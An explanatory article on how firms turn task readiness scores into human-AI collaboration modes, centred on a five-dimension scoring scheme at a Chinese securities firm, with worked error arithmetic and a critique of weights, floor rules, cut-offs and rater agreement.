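# Choosing a human-machine collaboration mode for an AI agent from a readiness assessment

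## What a readiness assessment has to decide

A readiness assessment rates how suitable a task is for an AI agent to carry out, on one or more dimensions. An AI agent is software built around an AI model, now usually a large language model, that produces text and also acts in other systems, such as by looking up records, running code or filing documents. Organisations use the rating to choose a collaboration mode, which is how a person and the agent divide the work of doing the task and checking it. They rate individual tasks, which are smaller than jobs or process steps and have their own input, output and test of completion.

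A quarterly compliance report at a securities firm is a task of this kind. The input is trading records, the output is a document in a fixed template, and the work is complete when every field holds the right figure. Under sampled audit, the agent would send the reports without approval and a person would check a fraction of them later. Under approval before release, the agent would prepare each report and a compliance officer would have to accept it before it was sent. In human-led work, the officer would write the report and the agent would help, for example by fetching figures or pointing out an empty field. In fully human work, the agent would have no part.

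The agent may be equally good at the template in the first three cases, but they differ in who can catch a wrong figure, and when. Li and Ye (2026) give almost the same example in *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*. In their example, securities law forbids AI-generated statements to investors without human sign-off, so a licensed officer must approve every compliance report before release. If a new provision exempted internal reports, the firm would require approval only for external ones. The mode for internal reports would then change even though the agent had not.

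### From ratings to a mode

Schemes for choosing a collaboration mode use different terms but share three steps. Someone rates the task or the agent on one or more dimensions. A rule combines the ratings into a level or a cell of a table. The organisation then adopts the mode that corresponds to that level or cell.

The same ratings can lead to different collaboration modes, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose the firm scores its compliance report from 1 to 5 on two dimensions. Complexity gets 1 because filling a template is simple, and the consequence of an error gets 4 because sending a regulator a false figure is serious. The average is 2.5, so the report goes to sampled audit if the firm has set 2.5 as the upper limit for that mode. If the firm adds a floor rule, which sets a minimum of human involvement when one dimension is high, regardless of the other scores, the report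 needs approval before release.

Each step therefore needs its own evidence. The ratings are usually tested by inter-rater agreement, which is how far independent raters give the same score beyond chance. It is often reported as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual test of the combined score is whether the agent, working alone, succeeds more often on tasks that score as more suitable. The mode is usually tested by counting the errors that remain after the human checking it provides. Good results for one step do not guarantee good results for the others. For example, two officers can agree perfectly that the report is easy, and the agent can still pull figures from the wrong quarter.

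### Levels of automation

The idea of dividing work between humans and machines by degrees is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined how an operator controls a remote undersea vehicle, with its manipulators and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Most later scales derive from its ten-level scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, still traces its autonomy levels to that scale.

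A single scale assigns one level of automation to a whole task, even when the task has several parts. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the compliance report, a firm could completely automate collecting the trading records, almost completely automate comparing them with limits, leave the wording of an exception to the officer, and have a person send the report.

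They also ranked the criteria for choosing, putting the automation's effect on human performance first, and the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions or actions second. A readiness score that rates only how hard a task is and how serious an error would be leaves out their primary criterion, because it doesn't estimate how well the officer will check the fortieth report of the afternoon.

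Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, studied how much of a task people want to delegate to AI. They proposed that the decision depends on four factors: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They collected 1,000 responses about 100 tasks on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In each response, a person rated the components of each factor for one task and chose one of four degrees of delegation, from no AI assistance to full automation. The most common choice was for the human to lead and the AI to assist, and no task had an average preference for full automation.

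Trust had the closest link with these choices. Belief in the machine's ability correlated with willingness to delegate at 0.52 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves and at 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. No component of risk showed a significant correlation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests, which counts somewhat against later schemes that make risk a main axis. But the survey measured people's preferences, not how well any person or machine performed the tasks, as Lubars and Tan acknowledge. Respondents also hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.063 in the first setting and 0.174 in the second on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect agreement. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) builds on the same four factors but records when users of a hybrid interface hand an operation to an agent and when they do it themselves. This is better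 evidence of what people choose than self-report, though a choice to delegate can still be a mistake.

### The user's role as a design choice

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes at least three ways researchers define an agent's autonomy: by how well the agent performs, by the role it plays, or by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) takes the last approach and describes five user roles. It keeps the model, tools, environment and request (for a research report on the use of generative AI) constant and changes only what the user does.

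As an operator, the user plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document when asked. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some parts of the work, such as the data analysis, and can take over the agent's parts at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences to an agent that plans and carries out the work, but cannot directly take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot resolve a blocker, needs a credential, or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

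The example changes only the user's part, so it supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is narrow enough. A readiness assessment can therefore estimate what would happen under each mode, but it can't determine the correct mode, because somebody still has to decide how much error is tolerable and how much checking to do.

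One proposed test, called an "assisted evaluation", measures the least help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success threshold, the evaluators add user involvement one level at a time until it passes. This minimum depends largely on the agent's capability, and an organisation may have good reasons to give more help than the agent needs.

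The word "approver" can mislead here. In approval before release a person must accept every output. The approver in the five-role scheme signs off only what the agent, or the user in advance, has marked as consequential, and Feng and colleagues list two open problems with that: the agent may not recognise which actions are consequential, and a disengaged user may approve without looking. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, keep the arrangements apart. Their "human in command" must approve each proposal, their "human in the loop" receives the cases about which the agent is uncertain, and their "human on the loop" steps in at discretion. They derived these modes from public material on three commercial customer-service platforms, including product pages and promotional videos, so the taxonomy describes what vendors offer and cannot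 show how many errors get through. The vocabularies line up only roughly:

| Mode | Lubars and Tan | Feng and colleagues | Wulf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled audit | Full automation, plus a later check | Observer, plus a later check | Human on the loop |
| Approval before release | AI leads, human assists | Approver, if release always needs sign-off | Human in command |
| Human-led work | Human leads, AI assists | Operator | Human augmentation |
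| Fully human work | No AI assistance | None | None |

### Risk and complexity

The securities firm cannot tell from any of these role schemes which row its report belongs in. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) try to provide a way to choose in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*. They rate a task's risk and complexity at three levels each and assign one of three AI roles to each region of the resulting nine-cell grid. Autonomous AI works with little human involvement and suits simple, low-risk tasks such as approving routine time-off requests. Assistive AI shares the work with a person and covers much of the middle of the grid. They reserve adversarial AI, which challenges the human's reasoning, for decisions that are both risky and complex, such as medical diagnosis. Broadly, risk determines how much human oversight a task needs, and complexity determines what kind of support the AI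 gives.

The collaboration mode for the compliance report depends heavily on its risk rating. Afroogh and colleagues place the creation of standard reports at low risk and moderate complexity, where partial automation with periodic validation is enough, which is close to sampled audit. They place financial auditing at high risk and moderate complexity, where the AI flags anomalies and a human makes the final decision. A compliance report built from a template resembles both tasks. Their risk definitions do not settle which rating applies, because "sensitive information" appears in the descriptions of both intermediate and high risk.

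The scheme also gives firms no consistent rule for when to leave an office task entirely to people. One passage finds no justification for people working without any AI involvement. Another, drawing on research into patient pathways, advises against using AI at all for intermediate-risk patients whose condition is highly uncertain.

The evidence behind the grid is indirect. Afroogh and colleagues rely on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The result depended on whether the task was to decide or to create something, and even more on whether the human or the AI was better when working alone. Neither factor is an axis of the grid. Afroogh and colleagues leave validating the framework in specific fields to future work.

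### What checking leaves behind

Whether a mode reduces errors is a matter of arithmetic once four quantities are known. Let p be the agent's error rate, the fraction of its outputs that are wrong before anyone looks at them. The review share, r, is the fraction of outputs that a person checks. The detection rate, d, is the fraction of wrong outputs that the reviewer finds and corrects among those checked. Reviewers also sometimes spoil correct work, and f is the rate at which they do so among the correct outputs they check. If the reviewer picks outputs at random, the remaining error, the fraction of outputs still wrong after all human checking, is

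remaining error = p(1 − rd) + (1 − p)rf

The first term represents the agent's mistakes that remain after review. The reviewer corrects a wrong output only if they select it and catch the mistake, which happens with probability rd. The second term represents correct outputs that the reviewer selects and makes wrong. The formula does not include inter-rater agreement. A trial of the agent working alone can measure p but not the other three variables.

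The formula assumes that the cases a person checks are chosen at random. If the agent instead refers the cases it is unsure about, and those do contain more errors than the rest, the formula overstates the errors that remain. Mistakes the agent makes confidently still get through, though.

If an agent gets 5% of 1,000 compliance reports wrong, 50 reports contain an error. Under a 5% audit, a person checks 50 reports chosen at random, which include an average of 2.5 wrong ones. If the auditor is perfect (d = 100% and f = 0), the remaining error rate is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%.

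Under approval before release, an officer checks all 1,000 reports. Suppose the officer catches 70% of the errors and introduces errors into 1% of the correct reports. The officer then misses 15 of the 50 wrong reports and makes between nine and ten of the 950 correct ones wrong. The remaining error rate is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 2.45%, about half of what the perfect auditor leaves. The perfect auditor would have to check 51% of the reports to do as well.

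The advantage of full review depends on the officer reading the reports. Requiring approval before release sets r to 100% but does not set d. An officer who accepts every report unread has a detection rate of zero and leaves the full 5% error rate, slightly worse than the small audit. Full review lowers the error rate only while pd is greater than (1 − p)f. With d at 70% and f at 1%, it raises the error rate once the agent's own error rate falls below about 1.4%. Both figures are invented for illustration, and only experiments on reviewers can replace them with real values.

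A small audit is useful mainly for the information it provides. If 5% of the reports are wrong, a random sample of 50 will include at least one wrong report more than nine times in ten, so the firm will probably learn that it has a problem. It can then repair the agent or require approval before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements as well. A clean sample of 50 reports is weak evidence for relaxing them, since an agent with a 5% error rate would still produce one about one time in thirteen. The audit itself corrects only the two or three wrong reports in the sample, after they have gone out.

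## How five task scores become four modes at a Chinese securities firm

Li and Ye, who supplied the compliance-report example, also built LARA (LLM Agent Readiness Assessment), a complete procedure for turning ratings into a mode. They developed it in the IT operations of a mid-sized Chinese securities firm with about 2,000 employees. Raters score a task from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, a formula averages the scores, and each range of averages corresponds to one collaboration mode. Despite the name, a low score means that a task is ready for an agent, and a high score means that people should keep doing it.

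### Splitting activities into tasks

Companies usually map their processes as activities, such as "system architecture design", and one activity can include both easy and hard work. Li and Ye therefore split activities into tasks before rating them. At the securities firm, they split 32 activities in project management, requirements, software architecture, testing and configuration management into 127 tasks. In 78% of the activities, the tasks fell into at least two of LARA's four levels. System architecture design had tasks at all four. When rated as a whole, it came out at the third level, where a person leads, even though three of its tasks were assigned almost entirely to an agent when scored individually. Rating a whole activity as easy is probably the worse mistake, because the firm may then hand an agent a regulated task within it.

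For each task, Li and Ye fill in a record with eight parts, including the role responsible, the input, the logic that turns input into output, the output, the test of completion and any constraints. The record must contain enough detail for someone to write an unambiguous prompt from it. Completing the records for the 127 tasks took about three weeks of joint work.

How a firm splits the work also affects the mode each part gets. Suppose the firm divides the compliance report into collecting the figures, filling in the template and releasing the document. Only the release might then carry legal exposure, and the first two tasks could score low enough for a light check. An officer would still sign the finished document, but a figure from the wrong quarter would look as if it had already been verified. Scoring each task separately does not account for errors that pass from one task to the next.

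### The five ratings

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | Remembering | Evaluating or creating | 1 |
| Data dependency | One structured source | Real-time streams plus unstructured external data | 1 |
| Interaction diversity | Fully independent work | Political negotiation across organisations | 1 |
| Compliance sensitivity | No compliance requirements | Maximum; errors may cause legal liability | 1.5 |
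| Innovation requirement | Fully templated | A breakthrough original solution | 1 |

The scores for cognitive complexity follow Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of kinds of thinking that teachers use to set learning goals. A score of 2 means understanding, 3 means applying and 4 means analysing. Li and Ye merged the taxonomy's two highest levels into a score of 5 because they judged that language models could do neither reliably in a company. They describe the taxonomy as a rule of thumb for model ability and give a counterexample. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could handle evaluation tasks on legal texts but failed at arithmetic, which is two levels lower.

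Outside evidence on this ordering is mixed. *DepthCharge* (2026), a paper on measuring the depth of a model's knowledge, summarises a study by Liu and colleagues that sorted 12 benchmarks by Bloom level. Models did worse as the level rose, which supports LARA's ordering. But the benchmarks barely covered the highest levels, so the support is weakest for the tasks LARA rates least suitable for delegation.

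*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) offers some evidence against this ordering. It tested models on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, using passages with one, two or three blanks to fill. People do markedly worse as the number of blanks grows, but the models showed no clear decline. The number of blanks is not a Bloom level, so this doesn't refute the ordering, but it suggests that a rater's sense of what people find hard may be a poor guide to where an agent will fail.

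### How compliance got its extra weight

Li and Ye started with 14 factors from automation research and securities industry practice, and grouped them into the five dimensions. They then ran a Delphi study, which polls experts repeatedly to bring their views closer together. Over three rounds, agreement among the twelve experts rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is complete agreement. The experts gave compliance sensitivity 27 of 100 points, which left an average of about 18 for each of the other dimensions. Li and Ye used the ratio of the two, roughly 1.5, as the weight for compliance sensitivity.

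Eight of the same experts then compared the dimensions in pairs, rating from 1 to 9 how much more one mattered than the other. The analytic hierarchy process, a standard method for converting such comparisons into weights, gave compliance 0.300 and each of the others between 0.160 and 0.190. Compliance's weight was therefore about 1.7 times the average of the other four. Li and Ye present this as independent confirmation of the 1.5, but the two figures match only loosely, and the eight experts had already sat on the Delphi panel.

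Nine of the twelve panellists came from financial services, and Li and Ye acknowledge that this probably made compliance look more important. A larger problem is that both exercises recorded opinions about importance and did not test whether agents make more errors, or more serious ones, on tasks with higher compliance scores.

### From five scores to a mode

The formula is a weighted average:

LARA score = (cognitive + data + interaction + 1.5 × compliance + innovation) ÷ 5.5

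The divisor is the sum of the weights, so the result stays between 1 and 5. Four bands turn it into a mode:

| Level | LARA score | Mode | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.0 to 2.0 | Sampled audit | Spot check of 5% of outputs |
| L2 | Above 2.0, up to 3.0 | Approval before release | Review of every output |
| L3 | Above 3.0, up to 4.0 | Human-led work | Does the task with the agent's help |
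| L4 | Above 4.0, up to 5.0 | Fully human work | Does the whole task |

On these averages, 60 of the firm's 127 tasks fell into L1, 44 into L2, 16 into L3 and 7 into L4.

Suppose raters give the compliance report 2 for cognitive complexity, because filling in the template means understanding what each field asks for. They give it 4 for compliance sensitivity and 1 for each of the other three. The weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 1 + 6 + 1 = 11, and 11 ÷ 5.5 = 2.0. That is the highest score still in L1, so if only the average counted, the agent would send the reports and a person would check one in twenty.

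Two further rules change the report's level. Li and Ye treat a task as borderline if its average is within 0.15 of a cut-off, as 11 of the 127 tasks were, and generally move it to the level with more human involvement. This moves the report from L1 to L2. They also require at least L3 for any task with a compliance score of 4 or 5, whatever its average, so the report ends up at L3, as human-led work.

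The boundary rule is less cautious between L2 and L3, where the mode depends on the compliance score. A score of 3 or more points to L3, and 2 or less points to L2. A task that averages 3.09 but has a compliance score of 2 can therefore get less human involvement than its band prescribes.

In Li and Ye's own example, L3 also requires more than the law does, since approving the report before release would satisfy the law. Under the floor rule, the officer has to write the report and the agent only helps. Many people in the industry would defend the stricter rule. According to City News Service's *Global AI Regulatory Framework, Human Oversight Urged Amid Tech Boom* (2026), finance executives at a 2026 forum in Shanghai agreed that human intervention should be a red line, and institutions described people as the main decision-makers with machines in support. But an officer can also make mistakes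 when copying figures into a template, and Li and Ye do not compare the errors left by human-led work with those left when a person approves the agent's work.

Because of the floor, the compliance rating alone decides the report's mode. If the raters had given compliance a 3 instead of a 4, the average would have been 1.73, too low to count as borderline, and the report would have stayed in L1. That one point moves the report from a 5% spot check to human-led work, skipping the mode that requires approval before release. Yet Li and Ye's definition of compliance sensitivity describes only the ends of the scale, so raters must work out what distinguishes a 3 from a 4. Raters agreed well on levels overall, with a kappa of 0.80, but they may still have disagreed about that distinction.

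### What the weight changes

A task with a compliance score of 3 and other scores that sum to 7 has an unweighted average of 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0, which is L1. Giving compliance a weight of 1.5 raises the average to 11.5 ÷ 5.5 = 2.09, which is L2. The weight moved four of the firm's tasks from L1 to L2, and the experts unanimously rejected an equal-weight version that left those tasks in L1.

The weight shifts a task's average by only one eleventh of the gap between its compliance score and its unweighted average. The largest possible shift is 0.29, and each band is a full point wide. For the task that moved from 2.0 to 2.09, the boundary rule alone would have been enough, because an unweighted average of 2.0 is already borderline.

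The weight can also reduce supervision. Consider a difficult task with a compliance score of 1 and other scores that sum to 15. Its unweighted average is 3.2, so a person would lead the work. The weight lowers the average to 3.0, so the agent would draft the work for approval instead. Giving compliance more weight gives difficulty less, so a task with no compliance requirements can get less supervision even when an agent is likely to do it badly.

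### Averages and floors

A weighted average lets a good score on one dimension make up for a bad score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes such as country rankings, points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, but in an average the weights set how many points on one dimension make up for a point lost on another. In LARA, two points of compliance are worth three points of anything else. A task with compliance 4 and complexity 2 therefore gets the same total as one with compliance 2 and complexity 5, if their other scores match. Li and Ye's experts said how much compliance mattered to them, but that doesn't mean they would accept this tradeoff.

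Giving compliance a larger weight wouldn't solve the problem. A task that scores 4 on compliance and 1 on everything else averages 1.82, so without the floor rule it would go to L1. Raising its average enough to reach L3 would take a compliance weight of more than 8. Compliance would then make up over two thirds of the total weight, and the other scores would hardly count. The floor rule moves the task to L3 directly and leaves the average usable for other tasks. At the securities firm, the rule moved three tasks, all from L2 to L3.

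Car manufacturers had the same difficulty with a multiplied score. Their engineers rate each way a part or process can fail from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and traditionally multiplied the three ratings. An article in Quality Digest compares a failure rated 10, 8 and 3 with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second causes a minor annoyance. The older method already required attention for any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the total score. A newer industry manual replaced the multiplied score with a priority table that puts severity first.

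LARA has no equivalent of the engineers' detection rating. None of its five dimensions describes how easily a person would notice a wrong output, although L1 and L2 both depend on someone noticing. Two tasks with identical scores could differ greatly in the errors that go unnoticed if one produces obvious mistakes and the other produces wrong figures that look plausible.

Financial regulators also use floors. The law firm 金诚同达 (2026) describes guidance that China's National Financial Regulatory Administration issued in June 2026, which treats generative AI in areas such as credit approval, underwriting and claims as high-risk. If AI used in a high-risk area is not explainable enough, it may only assist, and a person must make the final decision. An institution can't offset this by showing that the task is simple. The guidance covers banks and insurers, so it does not determine the mode for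 a securities firm's report, but its reasoning is close to LARA's floor rule.

Averaging is easier to defend among the four dimensions that describe difficulty, where moderate scores may partly offset one another, but it can still hide a serious weakness. A task that scores 5 on cognitive complexity and 1 on everything else averages 1.73, so LARA assigns it to an agent with a 5% spot check. Yet Li and Ye defined that 5 to describe work they considered beyond reliable model ability. A task that depends on real-time, unstructured outside data and is otherwise trivial also averages 1.73. Such tasks may be rare, since work that demands evaluation or creation usually also demands some originality. Still, an agent can fail because of a single thing it can't do, and LARA has a floor only for compliance.

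US federal agencies take the opposite approach when they categorise information systems. They rate the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the whole system takes the worst of the three ratings. Applying this rule to all five LARA dimensions would close the gap but send many more tasks to people. A floor on cognitive complexity alone would be a milder correction.

### Where the cut-offs come from

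Li and Ye set the cut-offs between bands with k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into groups so that each number lies close to its group's average. Each cut-off falls halfway between the averages of two neighbouring groups. Clustering the firm's scores into four groups gave cut-offs of 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, presumably after rounding. Shifting them by 0.2 changed the level of 5–6% of tasks, so the classification is fairly stable for this set of tasks.

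Stability doesn't show that the cut-offs are in the right place, because clustering uses only the scores. Suppose a firm sorts four tasks that score 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8 into two groups, with the cut-off at 2.0. If the firm then adds two difficult tasks that score 4.0, the best grouping puts the four original tasks together and moves the cut-off to 3.0. The tasks at 2.4 and 2.8 are now in the group with more delegation, although neither the tasks nor the agent has changed.

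Medical researchers have studied a similar problem with the cut-offs that divide patients into high and low risk. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* concludes that published cut-offs in heart medicine often reflect little more than the middle of the patient group studied. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that a cut-off should depend on the consequences of the decision. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A cut-off of 31% minimises the number of misclassified patients and detects 88% of the cancers. But they estimate that treating a cancer in time does 16 times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. That implies a cut-off of about 6%, which detects 98% of the cancers.

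LARA's cut-offs took no account of which tasks an agent got wrong, whereas even the cut-offs Wynants and colleagues criticise took into account which patients had cancer. To set the L1 limit by the consequences of errors, a firm would need to know the agent's error rate at each score and decide how many errors it could tolerate. A random 5% check leaves at least 95% of the agent's errors in place, so the L1 limit should be set where the error rate before checking is already close to tolerable. Li and Ye's pilot, in which an agent completed 95% of L1 attempts, is a start on measuring those error rates, but it did not determine the limit.

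Li and Ye considered reporting the score without levels but dropped the idea because practitioners wanted a clear instruction. One architect asked for "L1 or L2, not 2.37". The request is reasonable for someone who has to assign work, but a firm can report both the level and the score. Unless the floor rule applies, a task at 2.2 and one at 2.8 both need approval before release, and a manager could see from the scores which is nearer to human-led work.

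### Levels in different industries

Evaluators at a bank that tried LARA recommended a compliance weight of 1.8 to 2.0. Li and Ye suggest that a creative agency might lower the compliance weight to 1 and give innovation the 1.5 instead. They advise each industry to repeat the expert polling and then cluster its own tasks again, because new weights change the spread of scores.

As a result, L2 at a bank and L2 at an advertising agency share a mode but may carry quite different risks, and Li and Ye warn against comparing the labels directly. They propose converting the scores to equal weights before any comparison. This removes one difference between industries but can't ensure that an advertising agency and a bank mean the same thing by a compliance score of 3. A software vendor's claim that its agent suits "L1 tasks" therefore means little unless the buyer knows whose weights and cut-offs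 produced the label.

### Pilots, demotion and re-scoring

Li and Ye answer many of these objections by limiting what a score means. They call LARA a heuristic for deployment, and an L1 rating makes a task "a candidate worth pilot-validating under governance controls". If the pilot fails, the task moves to L2 and the firm investigates whether the cause was a scoring error, a limit of the technology or unusual data. The pilot is how the procedure corrects a bad cut-off, because it shows how the agent performs, which the score only predicts.

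How well it works depends on the size of the pilot. Li and Ye ran 20 attempts per task. An agent with a 5% error rate has a more than one in three chance of completing 20 attempts without an error, so an error-free pilot can't distinguish that rate from a much lower one. Once the task is live, only the spot check can find errors, and it misses most of them.

Li and Ye propose re-scoring tasks every six months, and also after a major model upgrade, a shift of more than 0.5 in the average score on any dimension, or a regulatory change that affects the compliance scale. The firm re-scores a representative sample of at least 20% of its tasks and calculates how far each dimension has moved. If the average movement exceeds 0.5, it re-scores all of them. If the weights have changed, it also recalculates the cut-offs.

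Re-scoring may miss the most important change, which is in the agent's ability, because the dimensions mainly describe the task. Filling in a template requires the same kind of thinking whichever model does it, so all five scores could stay the same even if the new agent were much better or worse. However, Li and Ye say that the link between Bloom levels and complexity scores needs updating as models improve, so raters would have to revise the scale as well as apply it again. Repeating the pilot with the new model would test it more directly.

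The 0.5 trigger is also too coarse to catch changes that matter under the floor rule. A 20% sample of the firm's 127 tasks is 26 tasks. If a new regulation raised three of them from 3 to 4 on compliance, the average on that dimension would rise by only 0.12, and the firm would not re-score the other 101. Yet those three tasks would have to be human-led, and similar tasks outside the sample would keep their old mode. Since Li and Ye scored the firm's tasks in early 2025, China has introduced rules for AI agents that require users to keep the final decision, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. After a regulatory change like this, a firm would do better to re-score every task on compliance, which takes one rating per task and far less work than the original assessment.

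## What the trials of the five-score scale show

Li and Ye tested LARA mainly by checking whether people agree on the scores. They also ran an agent on some of the tasks rated most ready. Neither kind of test measured how many errors remained after a person had checked the agent's work, so the trials give no direct evidence that LARA's modes are well chosen.

| Trial | Size | What it measured | Reported result |
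|---|---|---|---|
| Main scoring study | 127 tasks, 3 raters | Inter-rater agreement | Kappa 0.80 |
| Replication | 97 tasks at 3 other institutions | Inter-rater agreement | Kappa 0.73 |
| Splitting test | 22 tasks, 2 teams | Whether teams define the same tasks | 85% overlap |
| Tasks against activities | 49 tasks in 12 activities | Prediction of the agent's success | 100% against 67% and 73% |
| Sandbox pilot | 6 tasks, 20 runs each | Success of the agent alone | 114 of 120 runs |

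### Agreement between raters

In the main study, three senior architects at the securities firm scored the 127 tasks independently and then settled their disagreements. Their kappa was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.87). Given how the tasks were spread over the four levels, this implies any two architects chose the same level about 87% of the time. They agreed most on testing tasks (0.85) and least on architecture tasks (0.74), which had the highest average compliance score.

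Li and Ye also report 0.77 on Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for ratings that cluster in a few categories. AC1 never subtracts more for chance agreement than the kappa they used, so it can't be lower than that kappa on the same ratings. The AC1 they report is lower, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from different data.

A bank, an insurer and a securities technology firm then repeated the scoring on 38, 31 and 28 tasks, with kappas of 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. Their average, weighted by number of tasks, is 0.75 rather than the reported 0.73, but the difference is too small to matter. These firms placed 39.5% to 50% of their tasks at L1, close to the first firm's 47%, so the scale seems to divide IT work similarly across financial firms.

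Raters can also disagree about what the tasks are. Two teams separately split the same six activities into tasks, and 85% of their tasks matched in meaning. Their levels for the matched tasks agreed with a kappa of 0.82, which excludes the other 15% because those tasks had no counterpart.

Li and Ye also ran a factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together. The four difficulty dimensions formed one group and compliance formed another, with a correlation of 0.24 between the two. This gives some support to a separate floor rule for compliance, since a single average mixes two weakly related things. But the analysis used only the raters' scores, so it can't show whether either group predicts how an agent performs.

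### Why agreement is not accuracy

Before the main study, the architects attended a one-day workshop on the scale, during which their kappa rose from 0.65 to 0.82. They had learned to read the scale in the same way, which is useful but doesn't require learning anything about what an agent gets wrong. Li and Ye nevertheless cite the kappa of 0.80 as empirical support for merging the two highest levels of thinking into one score. It shows that raters can apply the merged score consistently, but not whether the two kinds of work are equally hard for agents.

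A much larger rating exercise has the same limitation. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate 18,796 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. The models chose one of four ratings for each task: no meaningful role for an agent, step-by-step assistance, partial delegation or full delegation. Under full delegation, a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

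Sonnet's and Haiku's ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.77, calculated with partial credit for near misses. The models still rated about a third of the tasks differently, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the lower rating for those. On the combined ratings, 2.4% of the tasks were fully delegable. The main result depended heavily on the model. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.3% of working time was at least partly delegable by Sonnet's ratings and 51.4% by Haiku's. Each model mostly repeated its own ratings when rerun, so random variation can't explain the gap.

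The human check was weaker than planned. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had registered a plan for three people to each rate 1,500 tasks. Instead, a group led by one of the two, with student helpers, rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' ratings. They didn't record who rated which task, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed. This matters because in Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which checked model ratings on 200 tasks from the same database, the four human coders disagreed substantially with one another.

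The human ratings in the delegation study agreed with the models' combined rating with a kappa of 0.85. However, the models placed 42 of the 50 tasks that people rated as fully delegable at partial delegation. These disagreements barely lower a kappa that gives credit for near misses, because the ratings are only one level apart. They may be the most important disagreements for choosing a collaboration mode, since partial delegation can require a person to review and correct the work before use.

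The ratings also depended on the model's opening instructions. When these described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it rated as at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8% on the same sample of 1,500 tasks. Nobody ran an agent on any of them, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe each number as "a model's judgement, not a measurement of the world".

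*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with results by asking three models to predict whether coding agents built on those same models would solve 100 software tasks. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of the tasks. When told instead to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

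These models date from late 2025. Newer ones may judge their own abilities better, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, and that newer or larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete.

Adding more raters helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially when they share characteristics. This is a concern when two raters come from one developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. LARA's three architects came from the same firm and workshop, so they could share mistakes too.

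Some differences between ratings come from choices about what to measure rather than from mistakes. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models rate the same 18,796 tasks on whether AI could at least halve the time each takes. The result counted more or fewer affected workers than an earlier index depending on the credit given to tasks that would need software nobody has built yet. More agreement between raters can't settle how much credit those tasks should get.

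The alternative is to judge finished work, as Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They asked experienced workers to grade the outputs of 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, and the workers considered 60% of the outputs usable without edits. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person lowered that share by only about 7 percentage points, so task length would be a poor basis for rating a task as safe or risky.

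Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed and limited answers to 700 words, so the results may not apply to an agent that has to find its own data. The graders also judged whether a manager would accept each answer, and a manager may accept a figure that is plausible but wrong.

### Scoring tasks or whole activities

Li and Ye compared LARA with a simpler method in one trial, using 12 activities from architecture and testing that contained 49 tasks in total. One group of raters scored each activity as a whole from 1 to 5, and a second group scored the tasks with LARA and combined the results. An agent then attempted each L1 task five times, and experts graded the outputs blind. The LARA group's predictions were 100% accurate in both areas, while the other group's were 67% accurate in architecture and 73% in testing.

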